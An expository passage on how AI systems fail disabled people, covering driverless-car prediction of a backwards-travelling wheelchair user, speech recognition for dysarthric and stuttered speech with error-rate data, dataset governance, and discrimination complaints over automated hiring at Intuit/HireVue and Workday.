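In her chapter of *Digital Accessibility Ethics* (Feingold, Treviranus and colleagues, 2026), Treviranus describes a friend with cerebral palsy who cannot stand but has strong legs, which she uses to push her wheelchair backwards. She crosses junctions fast, on a path that looks erratic. Pedestrians often think she has lost control and try to push her back to the corner she came from.

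In 2013 the centre was able to experiment with several AI systems that directed driverless cars to proceed, turn or stop at junctions. Treviranus tried them on footage of her friend about to enter a crossing. Every system directed the car to proceed. The developers all assured her that the systems had too little data on how wheelchair users cross, so she tested them again after they had been trained on a great deal of it. They still directed the car to proceed, with greater confidence than before.

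This is Treviranus's own account. She does not name the systems, describe the procedure, or give the number of clips or the confidence scores, either here or in the passage that Whittaker and colleagues quote from her 2018 blog post. Some details also differ between tellings. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) described a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and travels backwards in the same way. She predicted that machines would understand him no better than strangers do. She also announced "secret tests" of machine-learning systems for that October, but did not mention any earlier ones. She may know two people who travel like this, or may have changed details for privacy, and a two-page article leaves things out. But nobody could repeat the 2013 test from these descriptions. The account is reasonable evidence that such a failure can happen,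 but poor evidence of how common it is.

Her explanation has become firmer over time. In 2018 she wrote "I can only presume" that the models had relied on the average behaviour of wheelchairs, which is to move forwards. The 2026 chapter states this as the reason. Whittaker and colleagues, using the 2018 version, concluded that no amount of extra data could solve the problem. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for an American disability rights organisation, called this kind of evidence anecdotal and described the test as one in which the models failed to recognise the woman as a person.

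That is a different fault from the one Treviranus describes, and it needs a different fix. Driving software has to detect a person, predict where she will go, and plan the car's response. If the systems failed to detect the woman, they needed better detection, and more footage of wheelchair users might well have helped. If they detected her but predicted that she would roll away from the road, more footage of people rolling forwards could make the prediction worse.

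### How more data can raise confidence in the wrong answer

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how the prediction could get worse. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, so the estimate never reaches zero. The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that nobody knows anything about the true rate beforehand. It is only an illustration here, because real driving software uses far more than a tally and Treviranus does not say how the systems she tested worked.

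Suppose the software keeps count of how wheelchair users travel, and the friend is waiting with her back to the road. Rolling forwards would take her away from the car, but going backwards would take her into its path.

| Forward crossings in the data | Other crossings in the data | Estimated chance that the next is not forward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 9,995 | 5 | 1 in 1,667 |

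Going from 10 crossings to 1,000 probably improves the estimate for wheelchair users in general, but it makes the estimate worse for the woman who travels backwards. The 990 extra people also use wheelchairs, but they travel forwards, and the car has to predict direction.

In the last row, the data include people who travel backwards, at a rate of 1 in 2,000, but the estimate still strongly favours forwards. Treviranus (2024) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* that even "full and fair proportional representation" would leave the machine favouring the average. She pictures people's needs as a scatter of dots, tightly packed in the middle and further apart towards the edge. Disabled people are at the edge, far from the average and from one another, so they have "no statistical power". Footage of one unusual traveller may be of little use for predicting how another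 will move.

However, a car does not have to act on the likeliest outcome. If its designers count hitting someone as 10,000 times as bad as stopping for no reason, the car should stop whenever the chance that she will enter the road is above roughly 1 in 10,000. It would then stop in all three rows of the table. If the data contained only forward crossings, the estimate would fall below that threshold after about 10,000 of them, and the car would start to drive on. If 1 in 2,000 wheelchair users in the data travelled backwards, the estimate would settle near 1 in 2,000 and the car would keep stopping, however large the dataset became. So proportional representation can be enough if the decision rule gives enough weight to the harm. Designers can't raise that weight without limit, because a car that stops for every remote possibility will never get through a city.

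The car can also use her movements as evidence. Suppose her chair drifts towards the road for half a second, and this movement is 100 times likelier from someone travelling backwards than from someone about to roll forwards. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the odds that she is travelling backwards by 100. After 10 forward crossings, the odds of 1 to 11 become 100 to 11, a probability of about 90%. After 1,000, the odds of 1 to 1,001 become 100 to 1,001, or about 9%. The same movement produces a much lower probability with the larger dataset, which fits Treviranus's complaint. But 9% is still far above a threshold of 1 in 10,000, so a car programmed to be cautious would stop.

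Her explanation is therefore plausible for systems that base their predictions on the type of road user and act on the most probable outcome, but it doesn't follow that every statistical system must run her friend over.

### Why an audit can miss a small group

In the hiring test without captions, a single pass rate for all disabled applicants hid the failure of Deaf applicants. Guo and colleagues warn that overall accuracy figures can hide failures in the same way. Separate figures for each group help, but they can still hide a failure that affects one person. If a detector found 99 of 100 wheelchair users and missed only the woman who travels backwards, its detection rate for wheelchair users would be 99%.

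Small numbers also make it hard to tell discrimination from bad luck. Suppose 8 people from a group apply for a job, and each would have a 50% chance of passing a fair test. If the test is fair, 37 of the 256 equally likely patterns of passes and failures contain two passes or fewer. An auditor who flagged the test whenever two or fewer people passed would therefore wrongly flag a fair test about 14% of the time.

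Statisticians commonly accept a false alarm rate of at most 5%, so the auditor would flag the test only if no more than one person passed. If the test had cut the group's chance of passing from 50% to 25%, the auditor would still miss it 63% of the time. With 80 applicants and 20 passes, the pass rate would be the same 25%, but a fair test would produce a result that bad less than once in 100,000 times.

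Auditors can get larger samples by merging groups, but this can again hide failures affecting one group, and even narrow categories mix people whose needs differ. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analysed judgements by 135 people who use canes, walkers, wheelchairs or scooters about whether they could get past barriers shown in street photographs. At least 80% of an aid's users agreed in only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and aid. Surface problems, narrow pavements and objects in the way affected 30% to 60% of individuals in the opposite direction from their own group. A car that chose drop-off points to suit the average manual wheelchair user would often choose badly for its actual passenger.

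Some people can change category within a day. Guo and colleagues note that fatigue, or the timing of medication for a tremor, can change how well a gesture system works for the same person between morning and evening. A single test will record only one of these results.

Non-disclosure makes all of this harder, and privacy law can too. Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, which Treviranus co-wrote, that as companies store less personal information, partly because of European rules, they may have no record of disability to test against. This matters less on the road for wheelchair users, whose chairs are visible, than for deaf pedestrians, who look like anyone else and may not hear a car coming.

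People who do disclose a disability may be easy to identify. Removing names from a dataset gives little protection to the only wheelchair user in a neighbourhood, or to the only person there who receives deliveries of colostomy bags. The rarer a condition is, the more a system needs data about it, but the easier it is for a stranger to identify the people in that data.

Trewin and colleagues suggest a technical standard through which people could state what data they will release, to whom, for what purpose and for how long. They also suggest a data cooperative, in which the people who supply the data govern their use and share in any profit. Neither would make someone with rare characteristics hard to recognise, but both would give that person some say over who holds the record.

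### The research roadmap

Guo and colleagues' roadmap is the fullest early statement of what engineers could do about all this. It has four steps:

1. Identify where AI systems may fail disabled people.
2. Test those hypotheses, and find out how well existing methods for reducing bias work.
3. Build benchmark datasets that other researchers can use, and deal with the ethical problems of collecting them.
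4. Develop new models, bias fixes and error measures where the existing ones fall short.

Their paper is mostly about the first step. They suggest that a driverless car's pedestrian detector may fail if its training and evaluation data leave out wheelchair users or people whose posture differs because of cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or old age. It might not identify them as objects to avoid, or it might misjudge their speed and path. The second failure is close to what Treviranus says happened to her friend.

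Guo and colleagues compare Treviranus's test with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018 as she was pushing a bicycle. According to Whittaker and colleagues, investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and kept switching labels until it settled on a bicycle. Detecting her was therefore not enough to save her. This case is much better evidence than Treviranus's test because federal investigators examined the system, although it did not involve a wheelchair.

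For most of their concerns, Guo and colleagues claim only that a failure "may" occur, and they say that proving a suspected problem does not exist would also be progress. They point to one existing fix for misleading overall figures, a training penalty for differences in performance between subgroups. It works only for subgroups the developer knows about and can label.

The third step raises questions they leave open. May researchers collect pictures of disabled people from the internet, and who would check the labels? Can people with some intellectual disabilities give informed consent, and what should happen if they cannot? Will anyone ever know that a dataset covers every relevant group? The retracted autism photographs show how badly a project can go when researchers do not settle the questions about collection and labelling in advance.

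On the fourth step, Guo and colleagues expect that some people will need models tuned to them personally, an approach that had already worked in speech recognition for deaf speakers. They worry about a two-tier system, in which general models work for most people by default and everyone else has to make an extra effort. Trewin and colleagues are concerned that a system that routes people to a special model must first detect or infer something about their disability. Personal tuning is harder still for driverless cars, because a phone can learn its owner's voice over months, but a car may meet a pedestrian once, for a few seconds. She could carry a device that announced how she travels, but then she would have to disclose her disability to every passing car to cross safely.

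### Does AI have to favour the average?

Research on detecting mobility aids gives the engineers some support. *DROW* (2016), which presents a laser-based detector for robots, reports good results for wheelchairs and weaker ones for walking frames. It attributes the gap partly to having too few walking frames in the training data, the same diagnosis Treviranus heard. The detector also confused frames with wheelchairs, but it located both accurately whenever it detected them, and a robot that only has to avoid collisions may not need to tell them apart.

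*WheelPose* (2024) tried to fill the gap with synthetic images of wheelchair users, which it used to retrain software that works out the position of a person's joints. The existing software often worked well when the user faced the camera but failed when the user turned away and the chair hid part of the body, sometimes placing the legs on the wheels. After retraining, it detected several people it had missed completely, but it also began to detect people in empty wheelchairs. For a car, that is the better mistake, since stopping for an empty chair delays it by a few seconds. Moura would accept synthetic images only if they did not become a substitute for better data about real disabled people.

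*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that pedestrian detectors for driving were more likely to miss people who were side-on or whose lower bodies were hidden. It did not study wheelchairs, but a wheelchair user who crosses in front of a car is side-on to it, and the chair may hide her legs, so detectors may still miss her for these reasons.

Better test material has begun to appear. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) uses outdoor footage of volunteers with wheelchairs, canes and walking frames to compare seven detection models and three tracking methods. Its nine categories separate, for example, a person pushing an occupied wheelchair from the person sitting in it, but none is for someone travelling backwards. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle Applications*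 that earlier datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, although chairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance. They collected 467 images to test models that tell types of chair apart, so that driverless vehicles can suit more passengers. The models did well on clear images and worse on heavily blurred ones.

These results count against the claim by Whittaker and colleagues that no amount of data can help, since the right data clearly help some wheelchair users. But the studies are about finding and classifying people, while Treviranus's explanation is about predicting what they do next. Even if a detector found Treviranus's friend every time, the software that predicts her movement could still wrongly predict that she will roll forwards.

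She leaves more room for technical work than Whittaker and colleagues do. She rejects proportional representation, but developers can instead give rare cases far more than their share of the data. In 2017 she argued that systems that learn from unusual records, instead of discarding them, would handle the unexpected better for everyone. Her centre is looking for ways to make AI serve people who are far from the average, and she is working on a Canadian standard. She welcomes AI that turns speech into text or describes images, tasks where the user often wants the usual answer.

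Trewin and colleagues propose a method that suits the backwards traveller better than any group statistic. A team should choose some "outlier" individuals at the start, include them in the work, agree on what the system should do for each of them, and test whether it does. This avoids the problem of small samples when the right answer is known. One rejection is not enough to show that a hiring test is flawed, because good applicants sometimes lose out, but a system that tells a car to drive at a woman entering a crossing has failed, even if she is the only person who travels that way. Repeating the test after every update would also show whether the system has improved for most people but become worse for the backwards traveller, as Treviranus reports finding.

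### Cars on public roads

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the robotaxi company Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and that its cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) reports that the company's data show its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries, but that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

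In August 2026 a two-year-old fell on a crossing in San Francisco, and a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. Her father thought the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk*). It is mildly reassuring that the car stopped for a small person low on the ground, but neither a single incident nor an overall crash rate can establish how reliably these cars stop for wheelchair users.

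The comparison with human drivers also matters. Whittaker and colleagues quote the disability scholar Karen Nakamura as saying that human drivers constantly run over wheelchair users and claim not to have seen them. Suppose wheelchair users face 1.5 times the risk from human drivers that other pedestrians do, and driverless cars halve the risk for other pedestrians but cut it by only a third for wheelchair users. The risk for wheelchair users would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, and the risk for other pedestrians from 1.0 to 0.5. Wheelchair users would be safer, but the ratio between the groups would grow from 1.5 to 2. Anyone who looked only at that ratio would think wheelchair users were worse off. A disability advocate could reasonably welcome the cars and still ask why they reduced the risk for wheelchair users by a smaller proportion.

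A machine can also endanger people without hitting them. In an essay on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ), a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a powered wheelchair describes crossing a busy four-lane street and finding a delivery robot in her path. She calls the encounter life-threatening. By blocking her way, the robot could trap her in traffic.

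Engineers are more likely to think of such cases if wheelchair users help to design the tests. Asha, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how a wheelchair user decides to cross in front of a driverless car, working with a team member who uses a powered wheelchair. One person cannot represent all wheelchair users, as the disagreements over the street photographs show. Moura also wants disabled people without technical credentials to take part and to audit the software alongside outside experts. The brief puts prevention ahead of remedies after the fact and says the burden of proof should not fall on the people most at risk. Prevention matters here because an appeal can restore a wrongly refused benefit but cannot undo an injury from a car.

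## Speech recognition for disabled speakers: when more data does help

Speech recognition is the best counter-example to Treviranus's report that driverless-car software became more confident in a wrong answer after training on more data. When researchers trained existing speech recognisers on a few hundred hours of recordings from disabled people, the best systems made roughly half as many errors, even with speakers who were not in the training recordings.

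### Counting errors

Engineers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with a reference written by a person, and count the words it replaced (substitutions, *S*), left out (deletions, *D*) and added (insertions, *I*). They then divide by the number of words in the reference, *N*:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give an example in which someone says "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", which has one substitution in five words, an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which has one substitution and one deletion, an error rate of 40%, but is much easier to understand. For this reason the researchers also calculated a semantic score, which estimates how much of the meaning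 survives. The first transcript scored 42% and the second 90%.

*EasyCall corpus* (2021) tested two recognisers on spoken commands from people with and without dysarthria, a condition in which the muscles used for speech are weak or hard to control. One system's error rate was 7% for speakers without dysarthria and 62% for those with it. The other's rates were 27% and 135%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

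Different conditions cause different errors. Someone with dysarthria who has trouble with "st" may pronounce "stop" almost as "top", and the recogniser writes "top" because that is the closest match to the sound. People with Parkinson's disease often speak quietly, at a flat pitch, with a breathy voice. People who stutter may repeat a sound ("li-li-like"), stretch it, or get stuck in a silent block. Li and Wu (2024) explain in *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering* that recognisers learn from fluent speech how long pauses between sounds last, so they may mistake a block for the end of the sentence and cut the speaker off. Recognisers also tend to transcribe repetitions as unrelated words. Deaf people who speak may have a distinctive accent because they hear little of their own voice.

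Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates in speech recognition fell by a factor of five for people without dysarthria but only by a factor of three for people with it, according to Zheng and colleagues. By 2023 the rates were about 1.4% and 18%, a student on the Illinois project told IPM Newsroom in *U of I project aims to make voice technology more accessible*. One reason for the gap was a shortage of recordings of dysarthric speech. The largest public English collection suitable for repeatable tests held 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

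### The Speech Accessibility Project

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign started the Speech Accessibility Project in October 2022 to fill this gap, with money from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It first recruited people with Parkinson's disease, then people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a form of motor neurone disease) or speech difficulties after a stroke. Nearly 15 partner organisations helped find 4,500 potential participants in these first phases, and nearly 2,000 enrolled, according to the Speech Accessibility Project (2026).

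Participants record themselves at home, reading sentences aloud and answering questions such as how they would spend a rainy day. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions* lists the pay as $180 in Amazon gift codes for 600 recordings, with up to $90 more for a caregiver who helps. In Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, one of the partners estimates that the work takes about seven hours, so participants earn roughly $26 an hour.

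In 2025 the project held a public competition using a release of about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The organisers gave the teams most of the recordings for training and development, and kept the test recordings on a private server. No speaker was in both the training and test sets, and the final ranking left out any sentence whose text appeared in the training data. The results below come from that final test.

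| Starting model | Word error rate before tuning | Best result after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 (OpenAI) | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Parakeet (NVIDIA) | Not reported | 8.1% |

The organisers' headline figure is a 54% cut in word error rate, from 17.8% to 8.1%, but that compares two different models. When the starting model is the same, the cut is 41% for the older Whisper and 56% for the newer one. Some of the gain came from other techniques, such as splitting long recordings into short clips. Ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the untuned baseline's word error rate, so having the recordings did not guarantee an improvement.

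Before tuning, the newer Whisper made more word errors than the older one, and their semantic scores were level, so the general upgrade had not helped disabled speakers on this test. Tuning helped them a great deal and used less than 300 hours of suitable data, compared with the 680,000 hours OpenAI used to train Whisper.

More data helps more here than it did for the woman who travels backwards, because speakers with the same condition often share patterns of pronunciation and a recogniser can apply what it learns from one speaker to another. It is also easier to establish the correct transcript, since the transcriber knows what a participant meant to say if the participant was reading a sentence from a screen. Mistakes are usually less dangerous too, because people dictating a message on their phone can often correct it before sending it.

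The benefits have reached at least one commercial product. The Speech Accessibility Project reports that its data improved recognition on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

### Results by condition and severity

Zheng and colleagues reported separate results for only two of the five conditions, because too few people in the final test had Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or speech difficulties after a stroke.

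| Condition | Untuned Whisper large-v2 | Average of the five best teams |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 17.1% | 10.1% |
| ALS | 16.9% | 7.4% |

Both groups gained a lot. But people with Parkinson's disease supplied about three-quarters of the test recordings, so the winner's 8.1% mostly reflects their speech. It is weak evidence about speakers with cerebral palsy and no evidence about deaf speakers, whom the project had not yet recruited.

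Results also varied a lot within groups. The winning system's error rate, averaged across speakers with Parkinson's disease, was 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Because an error rate cannot fall below zero, a spread that wide means at least one speaker had a rate of about 30% or more. For speakers with ALS, the average was 5.1% and the standard deviation was 3.3 points.

The competition paper gives no results by severity. Speech therapists rated the recordings on a seven-point scale for how hard they were to understand, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that most were at the mildest level. The average can therefore improve without helping the people who most need better recognition. Suppose 90 speakers with mild impairments have an error rate of 5%, 10 with severe impairments have a rate of 40%, and everyone says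 the same number of words. The overall rate is 8.5%. An update that cuts the first group's rate to 3% lowers the overall rate to 6.7%, even if the second group's rate stays at 40%. Zheng and colleagues recommend comparing results by severity in future research.

### Transcribing a stutter

In December 2022, members of StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, decided to collect recordings themselves because speech recognisers worked so badly for them. *Our Collective Voices* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes their collection, about 50 hours of Mandarin from 72 people, as the first dataset of stuttered speech in that language. Two volunteers who stutter, Rong Gong and Lezhi Wang, held video calls with the other 70 participants. Each participant talked with the volunteer for half an hour, often about life with a stutter, then read out 200 voice commands,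 and was paid 100 yuan (about $14).

The StammerTalk community wanted repeated words and filler sounds transcribed as spoken, with marks for blocks, stretched sounds and repeated sounds. Most training transcripts leave these out, so recognisers learn to leave them out too. Tang, Li and Wu (2026) call this the "default erasure" of stuttering in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*. StammerTalk's members thought a word-for-word record was more accurate and affirmed that stuttering has a place in human speech.

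The choice of reference transcript can change the error rate. If a man says "my my my name is Ming" and the recogniser writes "my name is Ming", it has deleted two of six words, an error rate of 33% against a word-for-word reference. Against one without the repetitions, the same transcript has no errors. The Illinois competition scored each recording against both kinds of reference and kept the lower error rate, because some users want every word and others want only the intended message. This is a reasonable way to avoid favouring either group, but a system could remove every repeated word and still get a perfect score.

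Li and Wu tested Whisper large-v3 on the StammerTalk recordings against both references. They used the character error rate, which is calculated like the word error rate but with Chinese characters instead of words. A stutter counted as mild if it affected up to 5% of what the person said, and as severe if it affected more than 20%.

| Task and severity | Error rate against cleaned-up text | Error rate against word-for-word text |
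|---|---|---|
| Conversation, mild | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Conversation, moderate | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| Conversation, severe | 19.5% | 31.3% |
| Voice commands, mild | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| Voice commands, moderate | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Voice commands, severe | 66.5% | 59.3% |

For severe stuttering in conversation, deletions account for the difference between the two columns. Whisper often smoothed the speech by removing repeated words. It had more trouble with commands, which are what people say to a smart speaker, perhaps because a short phrase gives it little context for guessing a word. The model dates from 2023, so newer systems may do better. The severe group was also small, with only seven people for conversation and four for commands. The volunteers had asked participants who read the commands too fluently to stutter on purpose or reread the list, so the command recordings may contain more stuttering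 than those people's everyday speech.

Many people who stutter would be glad if a dictated email left out their repetitions. But removing repetitions from the transcript of a research interview changes how the person appears to have spoken, without anyone asking whether they wanted that. Developers could offer transcripts with and without repetitions, and the StammerTalk dataset includes both. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in ASR Technologies* (2026) recommends that auditors report results under several transcription styles, since communities may prefer different ones.

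*AS-70* (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports that tuning on the StammerTalk recordings of stuttered speech also significantly improved Whisper and another speech model. Label quality matters too. The largest public English collection of stuttered speech, Sep-28k, consists of podcast clips labelled by people who apparently did not stutter. Their agreement was only 0.11 for stretched sounds and 0.25 for blocks, where 1 is perfect agreement. When two researchers who stutter checked 2,621 of the clips, they changed the labels on more than a quarter.

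Tang and colleagues then wrote new labelling guidelines with people who stutter and speech therapists. The people who stutter noticed clues that others tend to miss, such as a change in breathing, and the guidelines warn developers against the common practice of cutting non-speech sounds out of training recordings. Lived experience improved the labels, but people who stutter still disagreed with one another, as did therapists, so there was no single correct answer.

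### Who controls the recordings

The University of Illinois manages the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings. It removes identifying details and shares the recordings with the five sponsors, and with other companies and researchers who sign its data use agreement. Recipients may use the data commercially but may not pass it on to anyone who has not signed. Disability organisations helped write the prompts and review the consent process. Participants are paid, and may eventually get products that recognise their speech better, but the published terms give them no vote on who receives the data or for what purpose.

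StammerTalk's members had more say, but less money and legal support. Li and Wu (2024) report in *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* that the community had no budget, paid staff or legal status in any country. The volunteers kept the recordings in an online folder that only the core team and chosen partners could open. A commercial company labelled the speech for free, using annotators who did not stutter. Gong trained them and checked their work.

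The public version of the dataset leaves some people out because they had agreed to different terms, according to StammerTalk. Anyone who wants the files must share their contact details and accept conditions. The organisers needed nearly a year and a good deal of legal help to deal with the rules for sharing the recordings with researchers outside China.

In a survey of 55 contributors, most said their main reasons for taking part were the value of the project and helping the community, well ahead of the money. They also enjoyed talking to someone else who stuttered. But Gong invited them to take the survey and handed out the payment for it, which may have discouraged criticism. One of the two researchers also stutters and had close ties to the organisers. The study is good evidence that disabled people can run such a project, but weaker evidence that contributors had no complaints.

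In *Govern With, Not For*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later surveyed 83 people who stutter in China and 66 in the United States, and interviewed eight advocates, about what they want from anyone who holds recordings of their speech. Respondents in both countries wanted to know who had access to their data and to be able to delete it easily. They would rather share recordings with universities and stuttering charities than with companies. On a five-point scale of acceptance, American respondents rated improving technology 4.3 and commercial product development 3.2, while Chinese respondents rated them 4.5 and 4.3. The researchers recruited through stuttering organisations, so people who stutter but have no connection to these organisations may think differently.

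The American respondents liked having a university hold the data, as the Illinois project does, but much of the project's benefit depends on companies putting the data into products. One compromise would be to let each participant choose whether companies may use their recordings, a form of tiered consent that some of the advocates supported. Removing a recording from the collection would still not undo its effect on models already trained on it.

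Small groups may struggle to draw up such terms. The organiser of a public library of stuttered voices told Li and colleagues that the group had used ChatGPT to write most of its release form because it was short of time. It occurred to him only later that a technology company might want the recordings.

The two approaches have since moved closer together. In 2025 AImpower, a nonprofit that had worked with StammerTalk, agreed to recruit people who stutter for the Illinois project. AImpower said its research had found that they were frustrated with speech products and strongly wanted to use them as easily as fluent speakers do (Speech Accessibility Project, *Project partnering with AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter*, 2025). Recruitment opened in May 2026, as did recruitment of deaf and hard-of-hearing people through Gallaudet University. AImpower describes itself as an advocate for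 contributors, which gives people who stutter a representative inside a large project, though an advocate may be able to object to a use of the data but not to stop it.

### People left out, and fluency as the standard

The new recruitment still leaves gaps. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) is open only to adults in the United States, and state privacy laws prevent it from enrolling residents of Texas, Washington and Illinois, where the university running it is based. Stroke survivors had to be able to read or repeat simple sentences, follow instructions and get online. These conditions make sense for a project that needs matching sound and text, but they exclude some of the people for whom recognisers work worst. StammerTalk's contributors were also easier to reach than most people who stutter, since they had found an online community in a country where the stigma of stuttering is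 strong. Nearly nine in ten of those surveyed were under 35.

Better recognition also doesn't change how listeners expect people to speak. The Illinois recordings are rated for "naturalness", with higher scores meaning more severe impairment, and researchers now use the rated recordings to train software that grades people's speech. A therapist might use such software to follow a patient's progress, but an employer who used it to screen applicants would be marking disabled people down for sounding disabled, and more accurate scores would only make the screening more consistent.

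The same problem arises when a person does the judging. If an interviewer takes an applicant's stutter for incompetence, a perfect word-for-word transcript would preserve every repetition for the interviewer to read. A cleaned-up transcript might improve the applicant's chances by hiding the stutter, but it would also remove the visibility StammerTalk's members wanted. An automated interview can also misinterpret a Deaf applicant's answers before a recruiter sees them. A better recogniser would reduce that risk, but an employer that treats fluent speech as a sign of ability would still have to change how it scores the interview, or let applicants answer in writing or in sign language.

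## Automated hiring: a Deaf applicant, rejected résumés and the duty to accommodate

D.K., a Deaf tax specialist, believes she was denied a promotion because of an automated interview. She is a Pawnee woman who uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked five tax seasons for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, when she applied in 2024 to become a seasonal manager. Intuit had her record her answers on a video platform from HireVue, a company that sells hiring assessments, and then turned her down. On 19 March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three partners filed a complaint for her with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Public Justice, one of the partners, announced it in *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025).

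### D.K.'s interview

The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* gives the fullest version of her story. In her first year, D.K. answered customer calls. Customers rated her highly, but one of her performance scores was low. Intuit used software to transcribe calls and check how closely staff kept to a script. Her manager told her that the software failed to recognise some of her words because of her accent, so it recorded departures from the script that she had not made. Her supervisors said they could not make the score more accurate, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

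She still earned a bonus every year. In 2021 Intuit promoted her to a role helping to support about 400 colleagues. In 2023 she joined its accessibility team and warned the team's chair that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but she heard nothing more.

The invitation to the HireVue interview arrived on 21 June 2024 and gave an address for technical support but did not mention accommodations. D.K. knew from experience how to request an accommodation, and asked for a professional captioner to type out the questions as the recorded interviewer spoke. She didn't ask for a sign language interpreter because the ones Intuit had supplied before could not handle tax terms. She was also afraid that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances. Intuit told her she could switch on HireVue's own subtitles. When she started, she found no such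 option and had to use Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, especially with complicated words. The assessment took her about three hours.

Intuit rejected D. K. on 13 August. Six weeks later she got an email with advice for future applications. It told her to keep her answers concise, to vary the way she spoke to suit her listeners, and to "practice active listening". In her published account, she calls the last suggestion "deeply offensive" and adds that whoever interpreted the results did not understand how Deaf people communicate.

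D.K. describes two problems. She could not be sure what the interviewer was asking, and software may have failed to make sense of her replies. The captioner she requested would have solved only the first problem. According to the ACLU, HireVue's platform can transcribe an applicant's speech, use a language model to interpret the text, and feed the result into another model that scores the applicant for various job skills, so a transcription error can affect the score. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognisers had a word error rate of roughly 50% for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. That is strong evidence about speech recognition in general, but the ACLU does not say that the study covered HireVue's system, and it has not produced a transcript of D.K.'s interview.

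### What the companies dispute

HireVue's chief executive told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint is based on a mistake about the technology, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment".

| Allegation | Evidence offered | Reply to HR Dive |
|---|---|---|
| Intuit did not provide the captioner D.K. asked for | Her account of the exchange | Intuit says it gives reasonable accommodations to all candidates |
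| The platform lacked subtitles | Her account | Nothing specific |
| HireVue's AI scored her answers | The generic wording and return address of the feedback email, and what the platform is able to do | HireVue denies it |
| Intuit knew that speech recognition could fail on her accent | Her low score for following the script, and what her manager told her about it | Nothing specific |
| Intuit rejected her because she is Deaf, Indigenous or both | The feedback on her communication, and her belief about who got the jobs | Both companies say the complaint is entirely without merit |

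None of these allegations is established. There appears to be no public decision from either agency, and the EEOC keeps its investigations confidential. The ACLU alleges at one point that D.K. found no way to turn on subtitles, but at another that parts of the audio lacked them, which is closer to D.K.'s own version. Intuit's emails and HireVue's records of the session should be able to show which version is correct.

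The claim about captions could succeed even if HireVue is right that its AI played no part, because an employer that refuses an effective accommodation for an interview may break the law whether software or a person scores the answers. The claim about biased scoring is much weaker if no software scored the applicant's interview. A person at Intuit then probably watched the recordings, and may have marked her down for her accent or for misunderstanding a question she could not hear. Replacing the software with a recruiter would not have protected her from either risk.

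D.K.'s lawyers also allege that being Indigenous and being Deaf combined to harm her. They cite research showing that speech recognisers do worse with deaf speakers, and other research showing that they do worse with Indigenous speakers of English. Neither set of research shows how well the recognisers work for someone who is both, and no employer is likely to have enough Deaf Pawnee applicants to calculate a pass rate.

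### A gap in a résumé as a sign of illness

The software D.K. complains about would have had a recording of her voice. Screening tools that read only résumés may never receive any information about disability, but the best-known lawsuit over them, *Mobley v. Workday*, now includes a claim that they can still exclude disabled people.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruitment software and been rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, drawing on Reuters. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected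 group more than others.

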